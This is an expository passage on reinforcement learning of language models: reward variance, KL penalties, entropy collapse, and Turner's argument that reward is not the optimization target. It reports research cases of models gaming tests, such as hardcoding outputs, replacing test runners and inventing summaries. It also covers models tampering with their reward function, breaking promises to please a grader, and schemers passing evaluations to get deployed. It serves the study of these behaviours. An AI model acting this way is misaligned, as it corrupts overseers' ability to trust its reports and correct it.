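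The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the average initial variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own scores, because a nearly flat objective barely moves the policy in any direction.

A reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs of answers it ranks correctly, doesn't guarantee that training will raise the true reward quickly. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the likely answers. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a high score to one good answer. With the second model, the time needed is at most proportional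 to the inverse of the good answer's starting probability.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The "true" reward came from an existing reward model, used in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models to imitate it, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward, which ranks all answers in the same order but gives them scores that are closer together. The table shows four of the seven rewards, all normalized to a common scale.

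| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in the training reward correlated at 0.98 with reward variance. The increase in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The flattened reward did clearly worse than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

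The negative correlation with accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general, because few rewards were compared and one of them was deliberately flattened. The comparison between the true reward and its flattened copy is more informative for models of learned goals. Training on each with the same compute produced different policies, even though the two rewards prefer the same answers and a theorist who assumes optimality would therefore expect the same policy from both.

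The best reward also depends on the model that training starts from. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that raised the true reward most was not the same for every language model.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

When developers train language models, they often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For an answer y with reward r(y), the objective is

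E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum has a simple form. Let

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. Even a fully converged run therefore ends with the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), and this policy doesn't maximize reward.

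Suppose a coding model gives three kinds of answer. Honest solutions pass the tests 80% of the time, answers that hardcode the expected outputs always pass, and failed attempts never do.

| Kind of answer | Reward | Starting policy | Optimum at β = 0.2 | Optimum at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 30% | 93.5% | 0.5% |
| Hardcoded | 1 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 99.5% |
| Failed | 0 | 69.7% | 4.0% | about 0% |

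At β = 0.2, the optimal policy earns 0.77 out of a possible 1, and it is mostly honest because most of the starting model's successes were honest. An observer who treated it as a Boltzmann-rational agent would infer that an honest answer earns 0.72 more than a hardcoded one, when it actually earns 0.2 less. To correct the mistake, the observer has to divide each probability by its value under the starting model before taking logarithms, which requires a copy of that model.

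If honest and hardcoded answers had the same reward, the penalty would keep their ratio at the original 100 to 1 for any β. Plain policy gradient without a penalty would make the ratio more extreme, because it reinforces the more frequent answer more often. Once such a model succeeded 99% of the time, the share of hardcoded answers would have fallen from 0.3% to about 0.07%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in a formal setting where a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With a vanishingly small penalty, the strategies that training favours keep their original proportions, while with no penalty the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. In both cases, the starting policy determines the balance between strategies that receive the same reward.

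### Plateaus in language models

For mathematics and code, a program can check each answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Training typically samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers get the same score, the problem contributes no gradient. With 16 answers per problem, a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries produces both right and wrong answers 15% of the time, and one that succeeds once in a thousand tries does so only 1.6% of the time.

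As training concentrates on the answers that already work, the model also explores less. Researchers track this through the entropy of the model's choices of the next token, the unit of text it writes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports such a collapse in many runs without entropy control. Performance R and entropy H closely fit the equation R = −a·e^H + b, which predicts a performance ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero.

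Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show why reinforcement learning can reduce a policy's entropy. Reinforcing an action that is already likely concentrates the policy, while reinforcing an unlikely one spreads it out. Entropy therefore falls when the likely actions tend to be the good ones, as they are in a reasonably well-trained model. In their experiments, runs that lost entropy early ended with lower accuracy, and average entropy over a run predicted accuracy better than final entropy did.

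A flat reward curve can mean that exploration has stopped while better policies remain to be found. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, reports that in some runs entropy dropped sharply and the reward levelled off below what the agent could later achieve. Training then resumed from a checkpoint before the drop, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, and the reward rose to a new plateau.

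A collapsed policy can also mislead an observer, because a choice the model makes almost every time looks like a strong preference. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the more entropy a model loses, the worse its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

Developers have long accepted that training stops short of convergence. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan and co-authors found in 2020 that the best way to use a fixed compute budget for this stage was to train a large model and stop well before convergence. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and co-authors revised how to divide the budget between model size and training data.

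Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for similar regularities in reinforcement learning, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fit the success rate R on held-out problems, after an amount of compute C, with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, about what they estimated for their best recipe, a run gets 90% of the possible gain at 3 times C_mid and 99% at 10 times C_mid. They fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it predicted the second half well.

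The ceiling A can change while the reward stays the same, so it is not the optimum of the reward. Computing the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling of one recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Petrenko and colleagues found a possibly related mechanism. Many algorithms limit how much one update can change an action's probability, and rounding errors trigger this limit too early for updates that would make rare actions more likely. However, the extra precision made little difference to a model of the same size trained with the final recipe of Khatri and colleagues.

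A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models with a lower pretraining loss do better at any given amount of reinforcement learning compute. In the smallest models, the only ones with enough data for a reliable fit, the pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling.

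The early part of a training curve may not show how close the ceiling is. Cheng and colleagues fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs, one with a ceiling and one that rises without limit with the logarithm of compute. The fits were often almost identical. When the runs continued to step 350, the one on mathematics stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one on mathematics and code levelled off.

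### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

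The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models solved more at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in another benchmark, they found that the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

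Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If training raises the success rate to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to 0% on the second, both measures become 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current training can reach. They also find that all six algorithms they compared fall well short of that limit, since a trained model succeeds much less often in one attempt than the base model does when given 256 attempts.

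Longer training may have different effects. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a small model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Cheng and colleagues find that training on mathematics can raise or lower pass@1024, depending on the task. On a planning task that their base model rarely solved, it raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a mathematics competition, the same training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@1024.

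Cheng and colleagues also sorted answers to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, averaging 2.66 against the base model's 3.24, yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies aren't necessarily new, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Their theory explains gains and losses at large k without any new strategies, because training can make a rare strategy common on some problems and suppress it on others.

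Part of the dispute seems to be about how much compute is available for training. A behaviour that starts with a probability of one in a billion is possible, but no feasible run would reinforce it unless training first made it more likely by reinforcing something similar. Predicting which goal a network will learn therefore depends less on whether a behaviour was possible at the start than on whether it came up often enough during the run.

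### Cheating that arrives late

Specification gaming, or scoring highly by unintended means, shows the effect of a low starting probability. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes the research group's attempt to get language models to learn it. The group wrote about 750 coding problems whose checkers have 26 kinds of flaws. In some problems, for example, a comment is enough to pass, and in others the submitted code can alter the tests. A second, secure checker separates real solutions from false ones.

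Qwen 3 models trained with reinforcement learning on these problems learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all. In the run shown, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap overstates the cheating, because many of the cases were genuine attempts that had bugs but passed weak tests.

The models did learn to cheat when their instructions told them to look for flaws. This fits the two-armed bandit, because the instruction raises the starting probability of an exploit without changing its reward. EleutherAI suspects another cause, that Qwen models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to the next.

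The group then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for flaws, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, a model from another family, both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen exploited less than 5%.

So a developer can't assume that a flaw in a scoring program will stay unused because one model failed to exploit it. A model with different habits, or a longer run, might find it. (Whether a model that cheats is after reward is a separate matter.)

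### Same optimum, different policy

Designers adjust rewards until training works, so a reward can depend on the algorithm it was tried with. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

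In one experiment, researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions, scored each agent on the real task, and ranked the reward functions by these scores. They then repeated the process with a different discount factor or learning rate. The agreement between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Many of these reward functions have the wrong optimum, and changing the discount factor can change the optimum too. A second comparison reduces this problem by varying the learning algorithm across 107 reward functions that all have the right optimal policy in the easier layouts. Agreement between rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Random variation between runs also lowers agreement, so these figures probably overstate how much the algorithm matters. But one of the reward functions gave an average score of about 139,000 with one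 algorithm and about 15,000 with another, over 30 runs each, and a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for the task. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. Of these 22, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Across all participants, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in some layout, including one that would have had the agent stand at the water and drink forever.

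If the policy that maximizes a reward function is not the one the designer wants, the designer may not notice as long as training never gets near it. The designer sees an agent that eats and drinks sensibly, and leaves the reward function unchanged. A better algorithm or a longer run may then produce the agent that only drinks. A theorist who assumed optimality would have predicted this failure, but not the sensible agent that came first.

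The starting policy's influence is another reason not to treat all training-compatible goals as equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw gives the same weight to a goal that the starting policy acts on in a third of its episodes as to one it acts on in one episode out of a million, though reinforcement reaches the first far sooner. A better prior would start from how often the starting policy already behaves as each goal requires. Developers could estimate this by sampling from the starting model and from checkpoints, at least for behaviour common enough to appear in the samples. These counts can't rule out a goal that never showed up in training, because pretraining may have left the network with a tendency that appears only in new situations.

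## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

A coding model that exploits a flawed test gets more reward, but it may not be trying to get reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For someone eating pizza, this would mean preferring the brain's reward signal without the pizza to the pizza without the signal. An agent can meet this definition without representing reward at all.

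### What an update reinforces

Turner's argument begins with the policy gradient update. For a language model that answers a prompt x with a response y and gets a reward r(x, y), *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a step in the direction

r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x).

For each response, the gradient points in the direction that makes that response more likely, and the reward scales the step. Doubling the reward for a response therefore has the same effect as doubling its step size. The network doesn't receive the reward as an input unless its designers add it. The paper studies training with random rewards, where the same rule applies but the reward no longer indicates whether a response is correct.

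So reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the network is mostly processing the trash and the can, so the updates strengthen rules such as "grab trash when it is in the centre of view". If the button played no part in the robot's decisions, there is no button-seeking to strengthen. (An early version of the essay said that reward only reinforces computations that already exist. Turner corrected this in November 2022, because updates can also create new ones. The remaining premise is that updates more easily extend what a network already computes than build an unrelated motive.)

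Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since pressing it would only make the robot press it more often in future. A robot that wants trash put away even has a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that it would end up pressing buttons instead of collecting trash.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it. Also, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

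This last answer works only when the reward matches the task. If a test suite accepts wrong answers on 1% of tasks, a model that pursues reward can score up to one percentage point higher than a model that pursues correct answers, and training can reinforce the difference. Turner's answer is therefore strongest when the reward is correct, which is also the case that definitions of goal misgeneralization cover.

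### Three claims under one title

Turner later separated three claims in the essay, and they need different kinds of support.

One claim is that the definition of reinforcement learning does not make reward the trained policy's optimization target. Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward, but this describes what the algorithm pushes the policy towards and leaves open what the resulting policy pursues. Critics of the essay mostly accept this point, which needs no experiment to establish.

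Another claim is that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. The original essay says that reward does not express how good an outcome is, and is therefore "not an optimization target at all". A later version says only that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained system's values, which is easier to defend. Potential shaping supports this weaker claim, since it made the long corridor look valuable in the mouse's reward function even though an optimal mouse did not value it.

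The third claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily seek reward. It could be false even if the other two are true.

### Optimal mice and reward-seeking mice

These claims don't mean that trained policies get less than the maximum reward. Suppose a researcher builds a test maze where pressing a switch registers a reward of 1 and eating the cheese registers none, and mice can tell what the switch does. A mouse that always takes the short corridor in training and goes for the cheese in the test has no regret in training, but it isn't a reward optimizer. Another mouse sometimes takes the long corridor in training, so it has some regret, but it is a reward optimizer because it reliably presses the switch in the test. More training could remove its regret without changing what it does in the test.

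One of the two properties can hold here without the other because reward and cheese always occur together in training. If the training mazes also had a switch that gave more reward than the cheese, an optimal mouse would have to press it.

Where a system could tamper with its reward during training, Turner's prediction that it won't aim at reward depends partly on the system falling short of the optimum. Convergence theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find an optimal policy, and an optimal policy would tamper with its reward whenever doing so yielded more reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold for real agents, which can't try every action because some actions would destroy them.

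### Planners, inner planners and designers

Some systems do search for high reward while they run, such as a chatbot that writes several answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. Turner accepts that some idealized agents maximize reward by construction. In 2023, Turner restricted the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without planning over a model of the environment.

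AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, is a harder case. It searches through possible future moves and uses a network to estimate who will win from the positions it reaches. The writer Gwern argues that such a system optimizes reward, because a long enough search reaches the ends of games and corrects the network's errors. Programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when that makes victory more certain. Turner replies that searching with learned estimates doesn't make the whole system care about the reward signal rather than something that accompanied it in training, such as winning. The sacrifices show that keeping pieces isn't the program's goal, but they can't show whether the goal is reward or winning, because in an ordinary game the two are the same event.

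Gwern also argues that the prediction fails even if the essay is restricted to model-free training, because such training can produce a policy that plans. Suppose a network repeatedly chooses between two arms, and the left arm gives a reward more often. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left arm. If the reward rates then swap, it keeps pulling that arm until many new updates have undone its training. A network with a memory that receives its past rewards as input and trains on many such swaps can learn to switch arms without further weight updates.

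This second network could work by estimating the odds that the arms have recently swapped payoffs. Suppose the better arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the network starts with odds of 999 to 1 against a recent swap. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before one, so five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵ = 1,024 and make it slightly more likely than not. A network that has learned to approximate this calculation will change arms after the fifth failure. It uses its record of rewards to get more reward, even though a model-free algorithm trained it.

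The example shows that model-free training can produce a policy that tracks reward. It doesn't show that the policy would choose reward over completing a task, because the only task is to pull the arm with the higher reward. Whether training produces a similar policy in a given system depends on the system's inputs, its capacity and how varied its training is.

In 2023 another critic pointed out that researchers select architectures and algorithms that produce high reward. Turner thought this selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward. The objection seems to give more reason to expect low regret than to expect reward-seeking motives. If researchers choose the method that gets the most cheese in mazes, they select equally for mice that want cheese and mice that want reward. Selection across many kinds of task might favour reward-seeking more, because working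 out what earns reward is useful in all of them. Turner mentions a similar possibility in the 2022 essay, for agents trained on a broad curriculum.

### Cheating and seeking reward

As language models began to cheat on coding tasks more often, readers asked Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner answered in December 2025 that it did not, and attributed the confusion to the term "reward hacking", which Amodei and co-authors used in a 2016 paper for two kinds of behaviour. One is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. The other is reward optimization, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner thinks nearly everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

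Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, measured how common specification gaming is. They built eight settings in which models can score highly by unintended means, and every model they tested did so in most of the settings. In one setting, a model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring code checks only the format of the answer. Some models invent a summary of the missing article.

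They also compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, which used reinforcement learning. The trained models gamed their specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to have a chance to cheat.

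Most of these settings can't show whether a model is optimizing for reward. For example, a model might invent a summary out of a habit of always submitting something. Two multiple-choice settings come closer to testing for reward optimization. In one, the model learns that the grader will give the most points to a particular wrong answer. In the other, it chooses between an aligned action with low reward and a misaligned one with high reward.

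As evidence about reward optimization, Turner cites a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers led the company's Claude model through increasingly serious ways of gaming its training, up to a chance to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, the model modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate fits the prediction, but a lack of exploration could also explain it, as it could for other models that were slow to learn exploits. Turner also notes that the experiment covers only tampering. A system could choose ordinary actions because they bring reward, and Turner knew of no reliable test for that motive.

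A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous. If it writes that an action will bring higher reward, it may value reward, need reward for some other purpose, be repeating claims about AI from its training text, or just be using "reward" to mean "doing well".

### What Turner withdrew

Turner no longer endorses one argument for the prediction, which was that reward-seeking would have to form early in training to become a system's main goal, when the system doesn't yet know about reward. This may be true of a robot that starts from random weights. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward, reinforcement learning and AI systems that pursue reward, so it can reason about reward from the first reinforcement learning update, and that update can strengthen the reasoning. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he hadn't analysed pretrained language models.

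Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, for this reason and two others. Models might imitate the stereotype of a clever AI that always wants reward, and it would probably be easy to deliberately train a language model to prioritize reward. But Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. To refute this prediction, a system would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time in diverse tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations to maximize reward.

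That last condition makes the prediction narrower than the essay's definition. A model that reliably gave up its task for reward would count as a reward optimizer under that definition, even if it never touched the reward mechanism.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published a test for such motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The definition covers models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

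They change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader rewards. They avoid stating this in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. In one of their examples, a model saw a stated grader preference as a trap and did the opposite.

Changing one belief isn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in the programming language Python, it may conclude that users like them too and use them to please users. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. They fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which the grader G prefers a feature f and a developer D prefers its opposite, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two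 copies produce f:

gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To average over features with different base rates, each rate p is replaced with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate already near 0 or 1 can't change much.

They first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the intended authority every time. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which started from one that already favoured the grader.

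The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It produced 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, one for each combination of three neutral coding-style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

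In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to complete the job. The researchers taught some copies that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught others the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
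|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2 in log-odds. Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model has to falsify reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

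Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks that the models could cheat on. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

### Which claim the measurements test

This study is relevant to the prediction that trained systems won't mainly seek reward, but not to whether reward is the target by definition or whether reward functions represent goals.

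The promise task comes close to the choice in Turner's definition. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the job finished, it usually kept its promise, giving up task completion for what it believed would bring reward. The documents made honesty more salient in general, which may explain why both conditions lowered the early checkpoint's rate. But salience can't easily explain why the gap between conditions was so much larger at the late checkpoint.

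The result still does not meet Turner's standard for refuting the prediction. The model followed a grader's preferences and did not try to change how the grader worked. The measurement compares only a few authorities, so something else, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, could influence the model more than any of them. It also can't distinguish a model that values approval from one that seeks approval as a means to something else.

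Højmark and colleagues also note that the o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. They had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the model hadn't adopted the beliefs. Fine-tuning could also change a model in unintended ways. They trust comparisons between checkpoints more than the size of any single gap, because a flaw in the documents would affect all checkpoints.

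The rise during training is still good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, and Turner's account of updates suggests why. Late in training, some o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the study, gives an example in which a user asks for an odd number, a stray block of text mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4. If such reasoning leads to high reward, updates will strengthen it, just as they strengthen trash-collecting in the robot.

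### A general drive or a collection of tricks

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion about the effects of training on flawed tests. They also trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with many different flaws, without telling the models about the flaws beforehand. Both models learned to cheat. Before cheating, gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat", and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success.

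The models also cheated more on new tasks, but unevenly. In one task, they could have found a file with the reward function and seen how to exploit it. They rarely looked, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov reason that a general drive for reward would have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever cheating increased reward. They think the models learned a collection of transferable tricks and a mild tendency to use them, though more capable models or longer training might give a different result.

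Højmark and colleagues, by contrast, take the jump from 33 to 86 points as a sign of a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, because their invented documents never mentioned the exploits from training. The two findings are compatible, since a model may follow a grader's preferences when it knows them but make little effort to discover them. Højmark and colleagues' models were given the grader's preferences in the documents, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to find them out.

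### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a framework in which Turner's view and its rivals are competing hypotheses. It models an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the AI's actions. A motivation for X is a pattern that predicts which actions will lead to X and favours those actions. A pattern gains influence when training reinforces the actions it favours.

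They draw a graph of causes and effects to predict which motivations will gain influence. In a simple version for a coding model, passing tests and scoring well with a reward model cause reward, reward causes influence after deployment, and that influence helps bring about long-term outcomes. A motivation is fit if pursuing it increases the AI's influence. For example, the motivation to get a high number in the reward log is fit if the model raises the number by passing tests, but not if it edits the log without changing the reward used in training.

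Three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit under this model. Fitness-seekers want reward or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers want a long-term outcome and seek influence to bring it about. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together produce the best-scoring behaviour. All three can behave identically in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes further varieties of fitness-seeker, such as an AI that wants to be deployed even at the expense of reward. It doesn't count rote habits like hardcoding test answers as fitness-seeking, which matches Turner's distinction.

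If the reward is flawed, the motive developers intended isn't maximally fit. It may still survive, because training doesn't reach the optimum and the starting model makes some motives more likely than others. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, where a hypothesis with a high prior can remain plausible even if another fits the evidence better. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It multiplies each motive's starting share by exp(reward/β), as in the formula for training with a penalty. A smaller β means stronger selection.

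| Motive | Average reward | Start | β = 0.2 | β = 0.02 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions | 0.95 | 90% | 88% | 42% | 0% |
| Kludge | 1 | 9% | 11% | 52% | 90% |
| Seek reward | 1 | 1% | 1% | 6% | 10% |

Stronger selection removes the intended motive but leaves the ratio of the other two at 9 to 1. Someone who assumed optimal training would wrongly rule out the intended motive at β = 0.02, and still couldn't tell from rewards alone whether the model sought reward.

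Several factors could change the starting shares. A single motive such as seeking reward may be simpler to represent than many narrow ones, and it also works in new training tasks for which the model has no habit yet. Narrow habits are faster because they require less reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris also consider selection by developers, who test models before deployment. If developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour, a reward-seeker will accept and reveal itself, while a competent schemer will refuse in order to be deployed. Such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

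The model works less well if training depends strongly on its own history. For example, an AI that gets caught trying one exploit early may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. In May 2026 Mallen clarified that the model also leaves out how AIs might change their own motives by reflecting on them, which could be the dominant influence. Mallen also expects cultural processes among AIs to matter, as they do for people, once AIs can work coherently for long enough.

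### What this does to goal models

Turner's argument shows that training an agent on a reward doesn't imply that the agent wants that reward, even if its return in training is perfect. A model of learned goals that sets the agent's goal equal to its training reward therefore needs separate evidence for that assumption, such as the behaviour of the late o3 checkpoint.

Other inferences are still valid. A theorist can still ask which reward functions would make an agent's observed choices optimal, as Krakovna and Kramar do, because this describes the choices without assuming what the agent values. Bounds on regret also hold, since they concern how much reward a policy gets. The argument is also consistent with trained agents having goals. The robot in Turner's example pursues the goal of putting trash away.

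Reward itself is also a candidate goal, and it is unusually hard to rule out. Training on levels with the cheese elsewhere can rule out "reach the corner", because a mouse with that goal loses reward there. No scored level can rule out "get whatever the scoring program rewards", because an agent that competently pursues this goal does well in all of them, so an adversary that searches for high regret would find none. To tell such an agent from one with the intended goal, a developer has to create a situation in which the agent believes that the scoring program rewards something other than what the developer wants, and then examine the agent's choice rather than its score.
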